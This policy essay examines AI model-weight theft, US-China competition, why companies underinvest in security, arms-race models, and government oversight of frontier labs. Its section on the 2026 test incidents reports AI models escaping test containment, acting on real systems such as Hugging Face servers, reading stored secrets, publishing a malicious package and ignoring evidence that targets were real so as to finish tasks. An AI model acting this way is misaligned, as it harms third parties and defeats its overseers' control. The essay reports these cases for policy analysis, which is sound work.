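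Aschenbrenner expected American secrets to be worth much more, perhaps the equivalent of 10 to 100 times as much compute. At the historical rate, methods take a little over two years to improve by a factor of ten, and almost four and a half years to improve by a factor of 100. He expected American companies to get years ahead if they kept their secrets. But if Chinese methods are only as far behind as Chinese models, which trail by six to nine months, the missing insights are worth about 1.7 to 2.2 times as much compute. The true figure could be higher, because distillation may make Chinese models look better than the methods behind them.

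The historical rate may also be too low for 2026. Amodei describes drastically faster progress since the summer, which suggests that methods may now be improving more quickly. If the compute needed now halves every four months, 16 months of insights would reduce it by a factor of 16.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who cannot use an insight might still sell it to someone who can. China has the engineers and some of the compute, so it would benefit more than almost any other thief. Some insights lose their value within weeks because other people discover them independently, while some stay valuable for years. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the roughly threefold annual gain from better methods, so a country that stole every insight but could not get more chips would lack the larger source of progress.

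The Chinese company DeepSeek's models suggest that good methods can go a long way toward making up for scarce chips. V3 and R1 competed with leading American models on several tests and were reportedly trained with about a tenth of the compute. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its published cost leaves out the research done before the final training run. DeepSeek's results are also evidence that a Chinese company can develop valuable methods itself, which makes stolen ones somewhat less decisive.

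### A model that can do AI research

Most models lose value as better ones replace them, but a model that could automate AI research might keep its value because its owner could use it to build the replacements. Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal such a model just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own even if it had been far behind, and both countries would have to rush through the most dangerous period with no time for safety.

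Chinese companies would know how to use such a model. jacquesthibs reports that their leaders now openly discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the concept "a very plain idea".

Parrack's argument about compute suggests that the United States could regain its lead after a theft. The more research AI does, the more a country's speed depends on how many AI researchers and experiments its chips can run. Suppose both countries start with the same model, and American systems make ten years of ordinary progress in one year. A thief with a ninth of the compute would make about 1.1 years of progress in that time if speed is proportional to compute, or about 3.3 years if speed grows only with the square root of compute. Either way, the American lead is zero on the day of the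 theft and large again a year later, provided that nobody steals the newer models. The United States could move eight-ninths of its compute to safety research and still advance as fast as the thief.

That reassurance depends on the United States using its compute as a single pool. But competing companies divide it, and each uses much of its share to serve customers. If five companies split America's nine units equally and each used half of its share for research, each would have 0.9 research units. A Chinese project that pooled all of China's compute would have one unit, slightly more than any American competitor. Parrack lists this possibility as the first objection to the argument from compute. Centralising compute would be an extreme step for China, which has shown no sign of doing so, but a government that had just stolen an automated researcher would have a strong reason to take it.

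Aschenbrenner also thinks China might overtake the United States because it could build power plants and data centres faster and might skip precautions that American companies would take. But electricity is of little use without chips, so this worry depends on whether export controls keep limiting China's supply of them. If the controls fail, the US advantage in chips, which is the main one that survives a theft, will shrink.

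The United States could not undo such a theft, even with a large advantage in compute. China would permanently have a system that can improve itself, and might run it with fewer safeguards than its makers intended. If the main danger is that someone loses control of a superintelligence, it is not very reassuring that the Chinese project would reach superintelligence a year or two after the American one.

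### The cost of stopping

Harjas's remedy of not building future models yet would prevent their theft, but existing models would stay as exposed as before until security improved. The SL5 Task Force hopes that companies can reach its standard in 2028 or 2029, so a halt until then would last at least a year. If China's companies are six to nine months behind and kept going at today's pace, they would catch up with US companies before the halt ended.

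A smaller sacrifice, such as Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent slowdown, looks easier to accept. Over two years, it would delay progress by about 2.4 months, well under half of the current lead. Companies could keep working while they built better defences, though their newest models could still be stolen in the meantime.

The case for a halt is stronger if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says Chinese companies have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export rules and by distilling American models. If so, a halt would leave them with nothing new to copy, and they would slow down too. But if they are also making much of their progress themselves, as Toner believes, they would keep advancing during an American halt, perhaps more slowly than now.

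A halt would therefore be much safer if China stopped too. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, says that a country considering a slowdown must also get serious about "ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint". Parrack thinks the United States can slow down because of its compute, but also discusses the risk of losing its lead by accident. Compute protects against that risk more during a slowdown than during a full stop, since idle chips don't produce better models.

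Harjas's own summary suggests a narrower halt, since it singles out the race to build "a superhuman automated researcher". Companies could delay only that kind of model, whose theft would do the most damage, and keep improving the rest. The boundary would be hard to find, because companies automate their research with the same general-purpose models that they sell to programmers. A model could become a superhuman researcher before anyone had decided to build one.

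### When open models follow within months

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. If anyone can download a comparable model four months later, a company may seem to gain little by spending heavily to prevent theft. The Chinese military already uses American open models, according to The Cipher Brief, so it doesn't need to steal every model it uses.

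The value of protection depends on how far behind the rival would be without theft. Suppose a rival can always get a model that is four months old, and also steals the newest one every six months. After each theft, the American lead grows from zero to four months and stays there until the next theft, for an average of about 2.7 months. Perfect security would raise the average to four months, adding only 1.3. But if the rival would otherwise be nine months behind, as Ahmed reported Chinese companies soon may be, the same thefts would cut the average lead from nine months to three, so perfect security would add six. Security becomes more valuable as export controls and defences against distillation start to work, because theft is then the easiest way left to catch up.

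These averages understate what a thief gains from stealing an unreleased model. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that is four months behind the public release is seven months behind the first internal use. The lag can also be longer in the skills that matter most to an army or a spy agency, as it was in Kimi K3's hacking scores.

Even a lead of a few months can help defenders. Feith wants the United States to use frontier models to find weaknesses in its power grid, hospitals and water systems before the same abilities spread. Four months may be enough to find and repair many software flaws, but not to replace the equipment in a power grid.

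## Why competing companies may spend too little on security

A lead over China may be worth a great deal to the United States, but the company that holds the lead decides how much to spend on protecting it. If a foreign state steals the company's model, the company bears only part of the loss. The rest falls on others, and economists call such a cost an externality. The company therefore has a reason to protect the model less well than would be best for the country, even if its managers are careful and honest.

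### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and the country as a whole, including the company, $50 billion. The measure would save the company an expected $0.5 billion, half of what it costs, so a company that considers only its own finances would reject it. The country would save an expected $5 billion, five times the measure's cost. These figures are invented, but the same conflict arises whenever a measure costs more than it saves the company and less than it saves the country.

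The company will still buy some security. Suppose the chance of theft starts at 50 per cent, and five measures that each cut it by 10 percentage points cost $0.1 billion, $0.4 billion, $1 billion, $4 billion and $10 billion. The company buys the first two, which leaves a 30 per cent chance of theft. The country would want the first four, which would leave a 10 per cent chance. Gekker and colleagues think protection against the most capable states follows this pattern, because each extra layer costs much more than the last while the benefits spread across society. They conclude that market forces alone will not produce this protection.

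The company's loss also depends on who steals the model. A competitor that sold the stolen model more cheaply would take customers away, but the company might not lose any customers if an intelligence agency used the model secretly. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to stop industrial spies and much weaker ones to stop states.

Lawsuits could make a company pay for other people's losses, but only up to what it and its insurers can afford. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Victims would also have to show that their injuries resulted from a theft that a foreign government had good reason to hide. Amodei thinks liability cannot ensure safety without regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees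 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), because the companies' incentives do not match the public's.

As Google DeepMind has argued, one company's spending also does less good if another leaves a similar model exposed. Suppose two companies each face an independent 30 per cent chance of theft, and a thief needs only one of the models. The chance that at least one is stolen is 51 per cent. If one company buys the $1 billion measure, this falls by only seven points, to 44 per cent. If both buy it, it falls to 36 per cent. Acting alone helps even less if the thief can choose the easier target.

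### The cost in speed

Strong security also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their first two levels of protection for research secrets to burden staff very little, and think a company could probably reach the third while still looking like an ordinary company. The top two, which require separate compartments, government-style vetting and travel restrictions, would probably change how the whole organisation works. The slowdown therefore increases sharply at about the level where protection against states begins.

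A company that adopts security measures alone may fall behind if they slow its research. Suppose it leads its nearest American competitor by three months and adopts measures that slow its research by 10 per cent. It loses about three days a month, so its lead is gone after two and a half years. If both companies adopt the same measures, the leader stays ahead. Each might therefore refuse to adopt them alone but accept a rule that applied to both. Gekker and colleagues similarly warn that global competition may discourage companies from spending on security that they see as a competitive disadvantage.

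The company also loses more from a delay than the country does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads its nearest American competitor by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. The same delay uses up at most about a quarter of a national lead of six to 12 months over China. Even if the company stopped for a year, the country would lose only three months of its lead, because the competitor's model would then be the best American one. But that model would become the obvious one to steal, so the country would gain little from the delay if the competitor had weaker defences.

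### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model of this kind of pressure concerns safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses simple assumptions to model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
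- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Every bit of precaution therefore costs a team some of its chance of coming first.
- Only the winner's precautions matter. With probability s its AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
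- The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start with precautions of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either team is, each can gain by cutting its precautions. A cut of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to the team, so it gains 0.008. The cut also makes its AI 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until their precautions reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

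The result is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would have had if both had taken full precautions. Neither wanted this outcome, but if only one team had stayed careful, it would usually have lost.

In general, when nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium level of precaution is μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x / (en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team's capability is known to all, the strongest team wins and sets its precautions at its lead over the second team divided by e. If it took any more precaution, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. With μ = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

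| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The risk also always falls as capability matters more relative to corner-cutting (a larger μ), because skipping precautions then helps a team less.

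More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In 2026 the companies test each other's models as soon as they go on sale, so their situation is nearer the last column, where a close race is dangerous. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes precautions of only 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

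### From safety to security

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss theft, so using their model to explain weak security extends it beyond its original subject. The basic tradeoff between speed and safety still applies, because limiting staff access to information and restricting networks slow a team down much as safety tests do. Three differences affect the result.

In the model of the race, a disaster ruins the winner along with everyone else. But a company still has a working product after a spy copies its weights, so it has even less reason to be careful than the teams in the model. Unlike in the model, the losers' precautions also matter, because a state can steal from the company in second place. Both differences suggest that competition could harm security more than it harms safety.

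But security can also help a company win. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but in practice a company that keeps its methods secret also stops competitors from using them. A company that expects its secrets to leak to a competitor will guard them out of self-interest. This incentive is mostly to protect methods from commercial rivals, rather than to prevent quiet theft by a foreign state.

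Secrecy might also make the race safer, since the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take fewer risks when they know less about each other. The researchers suggest that teams could keep what they know secret when enmity is high or capability matters a lot. But the researchers also say that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, which matters if the companies need a common rule to stop racing.

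### Reasons the companies already have

Supporters of light regulation, as summarised by Arnold (2025) in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, say that companies do not need pushing because they already want to avoid both Chinese domination and a technical catastrophe. A frontier company's value depends heavily on its models and methods, and many of its staff care about more than profit. In the first example above, the company would buy the $1 billion measure if it expected to lose $10 billion from a theft instead of $5 billion. A company whose investors were counting on its lead might well lose that much if a theft became public.

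Arnold, a political scientist, replies that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state, even if it wants to. He relies on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. The report is good evidence that defences are weak, but it is poor evidence of an externality, because a paralysed data centre immediately costs its owner or its customers money. Even a company thinking only of itself should want to prevent that. Haste, ignorance or a lack of alternative suppliers may better explain the weak defences.

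The companies' security measures so far fit both views. Companies reveal more about their security staff and rules than about their budgets. Constantin reports that OpenAI hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years to run corporate security, and that Anthropic recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. These steps show that the companies take spies seriously, but they cost little compared with isolating a network or redesigning a data centre, and they protect against the insiders and competitors who threaten the companies' own profits.

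The timing of companies' progress is stronger evidence. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, whereas SL5 would take at least five years. RAND published its scale in 2024, so a company that began working toward SL4 right away should have reached it, or come close, by December 2026. The reviews reported that month placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. That is about the level companies would reach if they bought only the security that pays for itself. But the estimates may be too optimistic, and the companies' rapid growth has given them far more machines and people to protect.

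Companies could also compete to be the most secure. Amodei calls his strategy for Anthropic a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. This may work less well for security than for safety, because job candidates can read a published safety policy, but a company that described its best defences in detail would help attackers. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

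### Investors and computing bills

Anthropic's finances are the best place to look for commercial pressure because the company had to publish them before its shares began trading in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. A $1 billion security measure would use less than 1 per cent of the remaining money, so Anthropic could easily afford it.

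A company with Anthropic's finances will find it easier to spend $1 billion on security than to release its next model six months late. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic is counting on rapid growth to pay for them. Growth that quarter was still extremely fast, at about 45 per cent, but it had slowed, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to competitors' better models.

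The prospectus contains more direct signs of pressure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to people other than investors. That is unsurprising in a document meant to inform investors, but investors who judge the company by it will think mainly about their own share of any loss.

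The stock listing adds another kind of pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that demands for profit will test the company's promise to put humanity first. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to find out whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target. However, outside shareholders have limited power to make the company put profit first. Mowshowitz expects the founders to control Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of shares. They can ignore a bad quarter more easily than most chief executives, but they still have to pay for the computing they have ordered.

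### Delays that Anthropic has accepted

Anthropic has already delayed training a model partly to improve security. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.

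The company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that day. This counts against the idea that shareholders will always demand speed, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which may have led some investors to buy.

The delay may also have been less of a setback than it appears. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but he and Lifland are measuring different things. A company can lose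 weeks of sales from a late product while its research hardly slows. If Lifland is roughly right, a company can gain time for security without giving up much progress, and commercial pressure is a weaker excuse for not doing so.

Some readers doubt that Anthropic gave up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its chips to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, a whistleblower would probably come forward. The transfer of more than 100 staff is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, although Anthropic has not said how many of them will work on protecting weights.

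Two other recent delays had different causes. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Both decisions probably cost money, but they addressed customers' misuse and the model's own behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up to prevent theft of its models. Amodei has said that he may extend the training delay if security and safety have not improved enough by January. Each further week would give competitors more time to catch up or pull ahead, so it would be a harder test of Anthropic's priorities than the first six.

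## Decisions that companies take for the whole country

Commercial pressure can distort how a company weighs speed against security, but even a company with unlimited money and no rivals would make decisions for people who have no say in them.

### Six decisions

The United States has no federal framework for regulating frontier AI, so the companies make six kinds of decisions with national consequences largely on their own.

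- What to train. A company chooses which skills a model practises and what goals it learns. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.
- How to test it. The company decides which dangers to look for, how securely to contain the model during the tests, and which results would be bad enough to stop.
- When to use it internally. Staff can put a model to work on the company's own code and research before anyone outside knows that it exists.
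- Whom to give it to. The company can sell a model to everyone, to selected customers or to nobody, and so decides who gets a new ability first.
- How well to guard it. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have defences that could stop most criminals but not a capable state.
- What to tell the government. Officials often depend on the company to learn about dangerous test results, accidents and break-ins.

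All six require judgement about uncertain risks. Toner wants companies to publish at least an outline of their safety case, meaning their reasons for thinking their precautions are good enough.

### What the government can see

In her April 2026 testimony, Toner argued that the government sees too little of the technology's progress to manage it properly. Preparation takes time, so if a new model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals need to hear about it early enough to fix them.

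The government can get some warning of what new models will be able to do. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading AI companies support. He testified at a June 2026 hearing, transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), that the latest models' hacking abilities were in line with forecasts from more than a year earlier and should not have surprised anyone. If he is right, officials could have started preparing without learning any company's secrets. But they cannot tell from a trend which software a particular model will be able to break into, or in which month.

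The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release, according to Pan's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. It made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Trump's June 2026 order directed officials to develop classified tests of AI's hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier models.

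Tests before public release also come too late to reveal how a company uses a model internally. Suppose a company starts using a model for its own research 12 weeks before releasing it, and gives government testers access two weeks before the release. Officials then learn about the internal use ten weeks after it began. If the company never releases the model, they may never learn about that use.

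This matters most if AI starts to speed up AI research. Customers, academics and rivals can examine a model once it is on sale, but only the company can examine a model it keeps for internal use. An intelligence explosion would probably begin with an internal model. Toner wants companies to report how far they have automated their research so that an intelligence explosion could not begin in secret.

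A common objection is that every report to the government gives spies another place to look. Toner replies that spies can already penetrate the companies that hold this information. A copy in a classified government system might be safer than the original. Toner notes that the government could already use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence, to make companies share information through secure channels.

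### Withholding Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to a limited number of companies and government agencies in the United States and Britain so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. At the June hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, said that about 50 large companies had received a model "judged too dangerous to release publicly", evidently Mythos Preview.

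Anthropic gave up sales to take this precaution, which no law required. The decision probably made the country safer than an immediate general release would have. But repairs were slow. Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs a software security company, told the subcommittee that Anthropic had used Mythos to find and disclose 1,500 flaws, of which only 6 per cent had been fixed. That leaves about 1,400 known flaws unfixed, which makes the list of them worth stealing.

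Anthropic's choice of recipients also affected people who were not consulted. Meserole was especially worried about small operators in water, health care and local government, which have few security staff and may now be worth an attacker's time. Cable expected the greatest harm to open-source software, which nearly every service uses but which often has no large company supporting it. A government choosing the recipients might have given these groups higher priority or favoured its own agencies. Either way, Congress could have asked officials to explain the choice.

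Anthropic's restraint did not bind other companies. Pan reports that OpenAI also limited a version of ChatGPT specialised in security to people who defend critical infrastructure. However, a less careful company could have sold a similar model to anyone.

### The test incidents of 2026

Companies measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They usually switch off the safeguards that customers get, to see what the model can do without them. The test is therefore safe only if the model cannot reach real systems. Between July and September 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had reached real systems.

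| Company | Cause, by its own or press accounts | Who was harmed | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models got past the controls that were meant to isolate them, and monitoring did not cover the tests | Hugging Face, users of two other services, and OpenAI itself | 21 July |
| Anthropic | A misconfiguration gave the models internet access; Anthropic later also blamed reckless behaviour by the models | Three organisations, then others in a fourth incident | 30 July; fourth incident on 9 September |
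| Meta | A configuration error | One unnamed company | 5 August |
| Google | Unintended internet access, and a fictional target with the same name as a real company | Three companies | 18 September |

OpenAI's case was the most serious of those with a detailed public account. Its models ran their own code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so outsiders had no chance to discover its tendencies beforehand.

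OpenAI disclosed its role one day after connecting its models to the break-in, and five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. But it had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw models communicating with each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. After an outage in early July, engineers rebuilt the affected system and the company resumed its hacking tests.

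OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded earlier. It already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. By late August, OpenAI had paused some training and moved staff to security and alignment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

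Anthropic looked for similar incidents after OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July it started reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped its hacking tests. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. In one incident, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

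In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had since widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. It now concluded instead that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete their task. Anthropic attributed the earlier mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. It gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, access to records and staff for a further investigation.

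Meta and Google revealed less. Meta's model changed another company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. The public radio station WUWM (2026) reported that Meta confirmed the incident on the day it announced a new coding product, but would not give further details of what the model had done.

Google confirmed its three incidents from May only after The Wall Street Journal reported them in September. Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, said it had notified all the relevant companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), so Google seems to have waited about seven weeks to tell the public. Google did contact the affected companies, though Sabin does not say when. Its model stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies.

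The incidents are clearer evidence of carelessness than of haste. OpenAI ignored warnings and left tests unmonitored, while Anthropic failed to check whether its tests were cut off from the internet. Haste can cause such mistakes, but so can misunderstandings with contractors. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that Irregular and the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. It is reasonable to suspect that the race caused these incidents, but none of the accounts published so far describes a manager who shortened a test or dismissed a warning to beat a competitor.

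Government testers can make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the British government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which testers had deliberately let it access. Having the government run tests would therefore not by itself make them safe.

A stronger argument for public rules is that each company decided how much to reveal and when. In August, a letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose. Without such a duty, a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither.

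### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Giving the government more control also carries a danger, as its treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

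The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

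Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely in Anthropic's favour, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had first argued that Anthropic could secretly get into military systems through its software, but it later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That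 left only the government's claim that it could not trust the company. Lin found this hard to believe because the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the ban.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the parallel designation, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in the department's systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges later in the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI is, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. In April the court had also refused to suspend the designation during the case. It was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active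 military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The argument has some force, because every advanced AI model is unpredictable, and a secretary who can exclude one supplier for that reason could exclude any of them. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

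### Private judgement and public authority

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to decide which lawful operations its product may support. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier's limits create for military operations. In this case the uncertainty was probably modest, because Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. The company could not enforce them through the software or see how the military was using Claude. Still, a supplier that believed the military had broken the contract might refuse to provide the next version.

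The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Lin wrote that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. The dispute was about whether the government could go beyond ending the contract and try to cut the company off from other customers.

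Companies sometimes judge more carefully than the government does. Anthropic knew Claude's weaknesses better than the Pentagon did, and it wanted stricter limits on surveillance than the law imposed. But voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. The head of another company could accept every use that Anthropic refused, and the public would have no more say in that decision. Elected officials have a mandate, but they can abuse it, and Judge Lin found that the administration had. If Congress wrote the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance into law, they would no longer depend on the decisions of a chief executive or a cabinet secretary.

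The case for private judgement is also stronger for some of the six decisions than for others. The government can hire someone else if a company declines a contract, but nobody else can act on a dangerous test result or an accident that a company hides. Requiring companies to inform the government is therefore easier to justify than letting it direct their work. Toner says that AI policy experts of very different political views broadly support disclosure rules as a minimum.

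Such a duty would work better if companies could speak frankly without fear of punishment. In the California case, the government cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason not to trust the company. A company that expects to lose its federal business for raising a concern may report only what the law requires.

### Dissent inside the companies

Employees can tell the government what their managers do not, but they risk being fired. Toner told the Senate that existing whistleblower laws largely fail to protect people who report dangers from AI, because those laws focus on illegal conduct. If a member of the OpenAI team that saw the models misbehaving in May had warned a federal agency, that employee might have had no protection against dismissal, because the company had probably broken no law at that point. Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI after warning its board about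 weak security, although the company denies the warning was the reason.

Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help close this gap, and Toner urged Congress to pass it. A law could protect employees who report to Congress or to officials with security clearances, without letting employees publish trade secrets. Congress and these officials could investigate without exposing the company's methods to its rivals.

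Some employees have already spoken publicly. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google staff, in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, against the Pentagon. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

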